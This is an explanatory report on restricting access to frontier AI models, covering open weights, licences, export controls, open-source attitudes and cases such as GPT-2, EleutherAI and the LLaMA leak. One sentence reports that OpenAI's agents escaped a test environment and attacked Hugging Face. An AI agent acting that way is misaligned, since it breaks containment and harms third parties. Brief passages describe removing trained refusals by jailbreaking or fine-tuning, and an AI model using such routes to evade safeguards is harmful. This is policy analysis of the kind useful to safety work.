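# Restricting access to frontier AI models: open-source acceptance, user demand and enforcement

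## Frontier models and the ways access to them is restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Companies use them to write software, analyse documents and run long computer tasks. The same capabilities can help someone break into a network or, developers fear, work on a chemical or biological weapon. An access restriction is any technical or legal rule that limits who may obtain or use a model, or what they may use it for. Developers impose some of these rules on their own products, and governments impose others on developers. The rules have to work even on people who may not want them. Some of these people build and share AI models openly and think nobody should need permission to do so. Far more just want the best model they can get for the money.

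### Weights, hosted access and open models

Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called weights. In the law review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma count them in the billions and expect trillions soon. The code around the weights determines how the model turns an input into an answer, but what the model can do, and how well, depends mostly on the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, or change it by training it a little further on new data, which is called fine-tuning.

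People who use Claude or ChatGPT have hosted access. The model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API) without ever holding the weights. The provider can therefore log each request, filter requests before they reach the model, tighten those filters quickly, close an account or turn the model off.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it on local machines or pay a third party to host it. In either case, the model runs without the filters on the developer's servers.

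Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, divides a model into training data, weights and code. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) says an open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and either the data or a detailed description of how the developer built the data, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let you run the model, while open source lets you build a similar one. The research institute Ai2 released its Olmo model with the full training data and snapshots from during training, so researchers could add new facts to the data and watch when the model memorised or forgot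 them, which would be impossible with the weights alone.

The weights matter most for access restrictions because publishing them is irreversible. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy and share them, and the developer can neither delete nor repair those copies. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training does travel with the weights, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round it with crafted prompts ("jailbreaking") or fine-tune it away at little cost. Some users weaken the refusals by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless. Özcan and her co-authors also reviewed proposed technical fixes, such as encrypting parts of the weights or erasing hazardous knowledge from them, and judged them to be at an early stage. A provider of hosted access can still withdraw a model.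 In June 2026, Anthropic moved to disable two of its models for every customer on the day a government order arrived.

Some of a model's skill can be copied even if its weights never leave the provider's server. A rival with enough hosted access can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Providers can forbid this and look for signs of it, but they can't withhold the answers, because those are the product they sell. Some developers allow distillation, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which expressly permits it for its R1 model.

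Open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones, partly through distillation and partly through independent research. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate from Mozilla that the lag is just over four months. If that is about right, restricting only closed models keeps a capability out of general circulation for a few months, unless something also slows the open-weight developers.

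### Kinds of restriction, from weaker to stronger

These rules are listed roughly from least to most restrictive, based on how much room they leave someone who wants the model anyway. A well-run scheme near the middle can restrict access more than a badly enforced one near the end.

A developer can restrict access through licence terms, publishing the weights with conditions attached. Nobel and colleagues describe the usual example, Meta's licence for its Llama models, which requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence and has an attached policy listing forbidden uses. Such terms stop large firms with legal departments but do very little to stop anyone willing to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues recount the allegation that Llama models were used in Chinese military work, which the licence prohibited.

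A developer can instead require people to apply to download the model. This deters casual users and lets the developer know who has the file, but a single approved recipient can permanently defeat the restriction by leaking it. Özcan et al. propose this approach for models that cross a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. They cite dbGaP and the UK Biobank as existing examples, since both release genetic and health data only to researchers they have vetted.

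In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or a weaker version and widens access if nothing alarming happens. DeepSeek is considering staged release for some of its models under a risk policy it published in December 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and the developer time to notice problems. If the last stage is an open-weight release, staging offers no protection after that point.

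Regional blocks restrict access by territory, either because a provider declines to serve a country or because a government blocks a foreign service. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that by early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or barred it from government devices over worries about how the company handled data. These measures covered the app, which sent data to DeepSeek, but people in those countries could still download R1's weights and run the model on local servers. That was arguably fine because the complaint was about data handling, but the measures would have done almost nothing for a government worried about the model's capabilities.

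Under verified access, a provider still hosts the model but offers stronger or less filtered capabilities to users whose identity or purpose it has checked. Anthropic's Mythos 5 seems to be an example. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes it as the more capable companion to the public-facing Fable 5. Verification makes anonymous misuse much harder, but it doesn't eliminate misuse through stolen accounts or by dishonest customers, and it shuts out legitimate users who haven't been approved yet. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Philip Rathle of the software firm Neo4j says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently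 capable frontier models.

Pre-release testing makes access depend on how a model performs in safety tests. Developers mostly adopt this testing voluntarily, sometimes with government testers taking part. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. DeepSeek's new policy applies such testing to the release of model weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company rates each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may release it. A model that equals or beats the best one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model is at the global frontier,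 DeepSeek will not publish its weights without documented evidence of a safety margin. The company tests the weights without the filters of its hosted service, since outsiders would run them that way. It decides on the hosted version separately, so it can still sell API access to a model whose weights it withholds.

The lower tiers are defined relative to what others have already published, so each time any developer releases stronger weights, DeepSeek's own standard for release loosens a little. That may be reasonable, because withholding a capability that everyone already has achieves little. But it also means the policy follows whichever capable developer is least cautious. Nor can any test help with a danger that testers miss and users find after the weights are released.

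Under export controls, a government can require a licence for technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a reported jailbreak. The company complied, although it thought the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it exposed minor, and said that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the requirement at the end of June, after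 Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July.

The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted frontier model quickly, but not that it can do so precisely, since the order affected many people outside its target. The order also left open-weight models already in circulation untouched. Khawam argues that export controls can still have an effect on those models if they target the right chokepoints, meaning suppliers or intermediaries that many users depend on and that a rule can reach.

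The last way to restrict access is outright prohibition, a law against publishing, hosting or using some class of model. Such a ban is a current proposal for open weights, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what it would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A law can also amount to a ban without being called one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to keep monitoring them after release, and Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody who has published the weights could do this. They add that governments once targeted narrow kinds of open-source software, including strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software in general. A ban would stop law-abiding companies within the country, but it would not remove copies already on private disks or stop publishers abroad.

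### Who makes up the open-source community

The open-source community includes at least six groups that want different things, so it cannot accept or reject access restrictions as a single body, though people speak as if it could.

Foundations such as the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation look after definitions, shared projects and the open-source movement's standing with legislators. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities and that visible vulnerabilities can at least get fixed. Foundations have the most to lose from a rule that redefines openness, and they train few of the models that it would cover.

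Hosting platforms store and distribute model files. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. These platforms benefit from hosting many different models and would rather not judge each upload, but they are companies with known addresses, so governments can take legal action against them.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral have all released model weights, partly out of conviction and partly because a free model attracts users, increases demand for their other products and makes it harder for rivals to charge for the same thing. Companies with these motives can stop releasing weights when doing so no longer helps their business. Firms that host other companies' open models for a fee benefit from every strong release without paying for the training, so they have reason to oppose limits whatever they think about openness.

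Academic and non-profit research groups need to examine the insides of models, which a chat window does not allow. A download limited to vetted users might be enough for them if it included the data and code. Volunteers fine-tune models, shrink them to run on home computers and sometimes remove the refusals. They are the hardest part of the community to regulate because many work under pseudonyms, with no employer or contract governing what they do.

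Downstream users are the largest group and probably care least about principle. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, Cybernews reports. Such a customer cares about price and control of its data. It might accept a restriction that an open-source foundation would fight, as long as a cheap and good enough model stayed on the market.

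### Two questions

Whether the open-source community would accept limits on access to the most capable models is closely tied to whether strong demand for those models makes safety rules harder to enforce. Most people follow a rule they regard as legitimate even when nobody is watching, so the enforcer can concentrate on the few who do not. If people reject the rule, the enforcer has to watch, block and punish many more of them. Demand makes this work harder. The more a model is worth to its users, the more they will pay for a way around the rule, and the more revenue a provider gives up each time it turns a doubtful customer away. A rule that almost nobody respects may still hold if few people want the model. Enforcement is difficult when many people want the model and think the rule should not exist.

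## What it would mean for open-source communities to accept a restriction

Suppose a government requires anyone who downloads a certain model's weights to prove who they are. One developer thinks the model is dangerous and would have asked for the rule. Another thinks the rule is a mistake but believes the government had the right to make it, so he obeys. A third thinks the government had no such right and obeys only because he can't afford the fine. A fourth gets the weights from a friend abroad. A fifth switches to a slightly weaker model that the rule doesn't cover.

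Developers can respond to a restriction in five ways: endorse it, obey it because they consider it legitimate, obey it out of fear, evade it, or switch to something else. People who ask whether "the community" would go along with a restriction tend to conflate these responses. Only the first two count as acceptance, which means following the rule because one regards it as legitimate. Developers who obey out of fear look the same in download statistics, but they will probably start downloading again once they think nobody is checking. Those who switch models break no law and may not care about the rule, but if the new model is nearly as capable, the rule achieves very little even when everyone obeys it.

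### Why people obey, complain or leave

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the social psychologist Tom Tyler tested whether people obey the law out of respect or fear. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. He also asked whether they thought breaking each law was wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts even when they disagreed with them. Obedience was most closely linked to believing that breaking the law was wrong. People who felt obliged to obey also broke fewer laws, while the expected chance of punishment made little difference once he allowed for the other factors.

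Tyler then looked at where the sense of obligation came from and found that fair treatment mattered more than a favourable result. People who had been able to put their side to an official they found honest and neutral tended to keep their respect for the authorities, even if they lost. His evidence is limited because he relied on people's reports of their own petty offences, in a single city where the police and courts were long established.

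Most people already think shoplifting is wrong, so a law against it needs much less enforcement. Many open-source developers think sharing is good, so a ban on sharing would go against their consciences. A government would then have to rely more on developers accepting its right to make the rule, which is hard to do across borders. A French or Chinese developer has no obvious reason to feel bound by an American rule.

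In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could do without their money because the state covered its losses. Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain for longer before they leave, and managers listen to them partly because they could still leave.

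Exit is unusually easy for open-source developers. Anyone who dislikes a project's leadership can fork it, meaning copy the code and continue under another name. Forking a frontier model is less useful, because people can keep and modify the weights they have but very few could pay to train the next version. Voice is also easy, and it can accompany any of the five responses. A developer can fully obey a rule while campaigning against it, so loud protest is poor evidence that people will evade it.

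### The objection of principle

Many open-source developers object to limits on use before considering how dangerous a model is. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Open Source Initiative's standard for software licences, bars discrimination against persons or groups in clause 5 and against fields of endeavour in clause 6. For example, a licence can't exclude businesses or genetic research. The annotations give practical reasons: the process works best with the widest range of contributors, and clause 6 is mainly meant to stop licences that shut out commercial users.

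Other clauses rule out limiting downloads to vetted users. Anyone who receives the software may pass it on, and every later recipient gets the same rights without signing anything further.

A model with use limits is, by definition, not open source. But the definition doesn't settle whether the limits are wrong, since a developer can publish the same weights on the same terms under a different label. The moral objection comes from the free software movement, whose founders hold that anyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, a principle they call Freedom 0. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, raises a more practical objection in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. He says even well-meant use restrictions are hard to interpret, which creates legal risk for anyone who builds on the model.

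The definition applies only to licences, though. The annotation to clause 5 allows a licence to warn people about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but not to include the controls in its own terms. A developer can therefore insist on an unrestricted licence and still obey a government's limit on who may receive the model. The definition also does not require anyone to publish anything. It would, however, conflict directly with a law that allowed publication only under a licence that excluded certain users or uses.

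### Licences that limit behaviour

Some AI researchers think this tradition leaves developers with too few options. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) note that computer scientists expect each other to share code and models, but other people can use a model for something far from what its developer intended. Similar networks can look for cancer in a mammogram or recognise faces for a surveillance system. Ethical guidelines are not binding, and legislation is slow. A developer can hold the model back, as OpenAI did at first with its language model GPT-2, but Contractor and colleagues proposed a milder option, which is to publish models under a contract that forbids certain uses and take legal action against anyone who breaks it.

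Such contracts are known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The one for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, lets people adapt the model but forbids them to break the law with it, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime. These terms plainly fail clause 6. People who write such licences reply that developers should have a say in how others use their work, and that the alternative is often worse for openness. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that researchers who can't afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all. In their interviews with four people who had released projects under behavioural licences, a common theme was the tension between wanting to release openly and worrying about what others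 would do with the work. The interviews help explain why these people chose the licences, but four are too few to show how common their view is.

McDuff and colleagues found that RAIL licences covered 24% of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024, up from 1% in September 2022. Only the standard open-source licence Apache was more common, though RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. Much of the growth may have been automatic, because the popular image generator Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL licence that requires modified versions to keep its behavioural limits. Text-to-image models were the largest group of adopters, and many of their developers may never have made a choice about those limits.

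Licences with use restrictions may since have become less popular. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models have RAIL licences and 61.5% have open-source licences, although the two counts may not be fully comparable. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its early releases and later moved to MIT, a very permissive open-source licence, according to TechTarget. Nvidia has also replaced its custom terms with a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation.

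Restrictive terms are still common on models that people call open. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget reports that 40 were not closed. He classed half of those as open weights and half as "weights available", a looser category that can include limits on use. None met the standard for open-source AI. Many people evidently use models under such terms. They may accept the limits, may never have read them, or may not expect anyone to enforce them.

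That last expectation would be reasonable. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that the licensor has to detect a violation and then be prepared to go to court or arbitration for breach of contract or intellectual property infringement. An infringement claim could fail because copyright may not cover weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data". People who modify a model also sometimes republish it without its license terms.

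### Lerna: a limit from inside the project

In August 2018, Jamie Kyle, a developer of Lerna, changed the project's MIT licence to protest against organisations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Lerna is a free tool for managing large amounts of code. Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software* reports that the new licence excluded 16 organisations, including Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon and Northeastern University. Other lead developers agreed at first, but the team reversed the change within about a day. It also removed Kyle from the project.

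The maintainer who reversed Lerna's licence change apologised for having supported an "unenforceable clause", called the impact "almost 100% negative" and promised that any future change would go through a public and fair-minded process. The statement appears in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*.

Critics objected to the clause for different reasons. Ortega Froysa (2018), writing on a free-software mailing list, thought it violated Freedom 0 and the freedom to pass on copies, and doubted that it would stop ICE from using Lerna, since anyone could host a copy under a different licence. The legal blog post *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens* (2018) questioned whether the new terms could represent all of Lerna's contributors. *The Lerna license and ethics in software* agreed with Kyle about ICE but not with what he had done. Kyle also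 wrote a similar licence of his own, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as "Proprietary Free" (*MIT with Jamie Kyle Restrictions*).

The clause was removed so quickly that it's hard to tell which of these objections was decisive, and the excluded organisations had no time to show whether they would have obeyed it. The case does show that a rule can fail before any outsider has to evade it, if the people responsible for it won't support it. In Hirschman's terms, the objectors succeeded through voice and didn't need to leave, although anyone who wanted to could still have forked the earlier version under the old licence.

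### Linux: a limit from the state

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and each maintainer looks after part of the kernel. In October 2024, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that 11 maintainers linked to Russia had been removed from the official list. He cited "various compliance requirements", according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

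Serge Semin, one of the 11, wrote to the kernel's public mailing list that he had asked a senior maintainer for details and got none. James Bottomley, another maintainer, apologized and summarized the legal advice, which was that nobody could stay on the list of maintainers if their employer was under US sanctions or belonged to a company that was. He wrote that much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, and "we can't ignore the requirements of US law". He later said he was not writing in an official capacity.

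Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sounded much happier with the decision. He said nobody would reverse it and that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression. His response was close to endorsement, while Bottomley's apology reads more like reluctant obedience. Bottomley may have respected the law, feared it, or both. The Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions* warns that US sanctions carry serious penalties and apply even to people who don't know about them.

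The decision also drew plenty of protest. The Record quotes one coder who called it "the most disgusting and shady way of doing this". Some critics thought that excluding people went against what Linux stood for, while others objected mainly to the secrecy. One reader who commented on the article "Several Russian developers lose kernel maintainership status" on the Linux news site LWN had no problem with complying with sanctions, but objected that senior developers had slipped the change into an unrelated batch of updates without saying who it applied to. The reader said this left people wondering whether all Russians were unwelcome and whether Chinese developers would be next. Another reader replied that open-source communities had always had to follow the law where they lived. These comments come from people who felt strongly enough to post, so they don't show how most kernel developers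 felt.

By early November, one of the removed maintainers was back on the list. The Linux Foundation published general guidance, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), at the end of January, three months after the removals. Tyler's work suggests that people will resent an authority that gives them no reasons and no chance to reply, which is roughly what happened.

Some people willing to obey the sanctions disagreed about what they required. In *Linux banned Russian contributors*, Sanders (2024) gave the view of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, and called the kernel's approach defensible but unnecessary. In his reading, none of the Russian sanctions stopped Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the licence that Linux uses, and the Conservancy's own projects didn't need to copy the removals. He thought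 most projects couldn't work through the overlapping sanctions rules themselves. Unclear access rules for AI models could likewise lead cautious projects to exclude people the law allows, while others carry on as before.

Lerna and Linux both handled their changes badly, but Lerna's limit lasted a day while Linux's held, so poor procedure can't explain the difference. The law and its penalties probably do, along with Linux's heavy dependence on people and servers in the United States. But most people lost little from the Linux removals. Those removed lost their role in the project, but anyone could still download, use and modify the software. The kernel's licence didn't change, so clause 5 wasn't at issue. A limit on frontier weights would take away the thing developers want, and the Linux case is only weak evidence that they would accept that.

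### How deepfake developers saw their responsibility

A community can also discourage uses that its licence allows. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. They chose it because its leaders had publicly opposed uses such as non-consensual pornography. They interviewed eleven people, including developers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and were recruited through an invitation that one of the project's leaders posted in its chat server.

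The participants mostly felt unable to control what others did with the software. Their version was under the GPL, which lets anyone use it for any purpose and requires modified versions to keep the same terms. One leader complained that this gave the project very little control, although he had helped choose the licence. Switching to a restrictive licence now would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, and a moderator thought the switch would "kill the project" anyway.

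The leaders were also sceptical about technical limits. They had discussed a filter to block pornographic images, but anyone could read the code and remove it. One leader expected users to move to a fork with no filter, ethical guidelines or moderators, which would leave the project with even less influence. Others thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did, or compared the software to paint or Photoshop and put the responsibility on the user. One participant thought the filter would stop a lot of people, though not skilled programmers, because those who want to make pornography mostly want the result and don't care how the software works.

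The leaders could still control whom they helped. They refused technical support to people making pornographic deepfakes and banned some who asked for it. This was broadly consistent with open-source ideas of freedom, since nobody is obliged to work for a stranger. However, one leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

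Outside pressure had some effect too. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, had put it behind a login. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to that kind of blocking. He also adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub made it a condition of removing the login, although he saw no way to impose a rule on the project's own users.

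Widder and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from these interviews. Eleven volunteers from one project can't represent open source as a whole, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do. Some developers also dispute Freedom 0. The Ethical Source movement, which Widder and colleagues describe, gives more weight to a developer's freedom to decide what their work is used for. The technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke has asked whether the deepfake developers' justifications are "comforting fictions". Still, the study describes a position that is easy to miss in arguments for and against restrictions. The developers interviewed disapproved of certain uses and acted against them, but thought restricting the software itself was impossible or wrong.

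### Surveys and consultations

No representative survey of open-source developers on limits to frontier models appears to exist. One would be hard to run, because nobody keeps a list of open-source developers. It would also have to ask about compliance as well as support, because a developer who does not support restrictions on open weights might still obey them.

The closest thing to a broad consultation dates from February 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models and what the government should do about them. It received more than 300 comments from companies, researchers, advocacy groups and individuals. That July, it advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The commenters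 were people with the time or motive to write, so counting their views would be a poor measure of what developers in general think. They were also writing about much weaker models than those of 2026.

More recent evidence comes mainly from organisations. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering limits on American access to open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* and a letter that month from a coalition of technology companies opposed such limits. The Initiative's statement gives its own position and is not a survey of developers. It is voice in Hirschman's sense, because it argued against a rule that didn't exist yet and did not call on anyone to break one. It also said it was "sensible" to seek a more mindful approach to developing and releasing AI, and it recommended labelling and evaluating open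 models. An organisation that opposes cutting Americans off from published models could still support safety tests before a developer publishes new ones.

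## What developers did when models were withheld or licensed with limits

AI companies have withheld models, or attached conditions to them, since 2019. The way developers responded is better evidence than statements and petitions.

### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of believable prose. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights; the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's staff explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that they feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported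 that day. The company hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

Outsiders could copy GPT-2 without OpenAI's help because its design was public and its training text came from ordinary web pages. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that nobody had yet published a copy of the full-sized version. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to defend against machine-written text.

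The restriction lasted just over six months before someone published a comparable model, and just under nine before OpenAI published the original. OpenAI chose to end it, partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. Other groups had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. The last two months of delay probably protected nobody, though they may have been useful practice in staging a release.

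Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who thought he had copied GPT-2, announced in June 2019 that he would publish his version on 1 July. After people at OpenAI and elsewhere talked to him, he decided to keep it private. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that the field needed accepted safety norms before then. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so keeping it private made little practical difference. Still, this was a clear case of acceptance, since OpenAI had no power over him and he was persuaded by people who gave him reasons and listened to his.

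### EleutherAI: two years to match GPT-3

A year later, Leahy helped start the best-known effort to reproduce a model that OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access to it through an API, but never published its 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had. In July 2020, Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black set up a chat server for people who wanted to build an open equivalent, which grew into the research group EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe in *EleutherAI* how the group did all its research in public, so that anyone could watch or contribute at any stage.

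EleutherAI's volunteers broke no rule by training new models from scratch, using text they assembled themselves and hardware that companies lent them. Their first models resembling GPT-3 came out in March 2021, about ten months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but the larger one had only 2.7 billion weights. They released a 6-billion-weight model in June 2021 and a 20-billion-weight model in February 2022.

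EleutherAI never built a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta offered a model of that size to approved researchers in May 2022. That July, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers published BLOOM, which they had trained on a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download this alternative to withheld models, but its licence forbade some uses.

OpenAI never formally ended its restriction on GPT-3's weights, but the restriction mattered less as substitutes improved. A freely available model of the same size took just over two years to appear, mainly because of money. A worldwide group of enthusiasts couldn't afford to replicate GPT-3, although two people with a cloud computing grant had been able to replicate GPT-2.

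### LLaMA: one week

Meta tried something in between with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. On 24 February 2023, it offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and agreed to a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, notes that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks used to test it.

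A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Others quickly posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. The company didn't deny the leak, and its spokesperson said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Sam Boughedda reported for Investing.com. Takedown requests could remove copies from large websites, but the original link used BitTorrent, which lets people share files directly between their computers.

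In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who wanted it, including most businesses. The leak may have contributed to that decision, since there was little point in restricting a slightly better model when people already had the old one, but Meta also had commercial reasons to give models away.

Between March and July 2023, LLaMA's non-commercial licence mostly restricted the people who chose to follow it. Hobbyists who ignored the licence could use the leaked weights as they liked, while cautious companies had to wait for Llama 2.

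Similarly, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

GPT-2 and GPT-3 stayed restricted for much longer than LLaMA because OpenAI kept their weights to itself. Anyone who wanted an equivalent had to find the money, collect the data and train a new model. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to many people, so one recipient sharing them, or one person who got past the application form, was enough to end the restriction.

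### Licence terms that get lost

A limit in a model's licence can disappear without a leak or a new training run when a developer builds an application on the model, publishes it under a different licence and doesn't mention the model's terms.

To see how often this happens, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence details for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for projects that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They kept only projects whose code loaded a model, not those that just mentioned one in a comment. This left 136,375 projects, which used 6,999 of the models.

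By one estimate, where both licences were known, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Nearly all the projects in breach used a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, which often limits use. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept a licence of that kind.

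The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The team also checked the links against the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which gave 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study, which gave 1.1%. They argue that these tables miss most conflicts because they weren't designed for AI licences, which commonly require anyone who builds on a model to pass its terms along. That's a fair point, but their figure may be too high. Many projects probably contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such a project has to reproduce the model's licence.

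The audit also does not measure misuse. A developer who leaves out a ban on predicting crimes, for example, may have built a tool that only sorts recipes. The omission still does harm, because the next person sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that any limits exist.

### Ignorance or defiance

Developers who drop a model's terms might be rejecting them or might never have read them. Clearer labels could help those who don't know about a limit, but those who know about it and object will ignore the labels.

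Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects by choosing a different licence for the project. Most could have complied without giving up the model, which makes deliberate refusal less likely. The team suspects the causes were convenience, limited knowledge of licences and the platforms' default settings, although an audit of files can't establish developers' motives.

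*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit by the same group, gives better evidence because it covers terms that hardly anyone objects to. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do almost anything as long as they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the 4,077 models with permissive labels that the group checked, 95.8% didn't include the full licence text. Even when a model came with a complete set of notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them. Yet 74.2% of the GitHub applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own code, so programmers evidently know how to license software but haven't carried the habit over to models.

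If developers neglect terms this easy to follow, neglect probably also explains much of the non-compliance with stricter ones. Many models don't state any terms at all. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 32% specified a licence. The most popular models are better documented, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models had an acceptable-use policy.

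*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models, found that when people modify a model and republish it, the licence tends to change from restrictive to permissive. The researchers took this as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, however, because a careless person is likely to pick MIT or Apache, which are well known and permissive.

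Some users read the terms and ask about them. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that he thought Nvidia had adopted a standard licence partly to avoid answering everyone's questions.

### Models with their refusals removed

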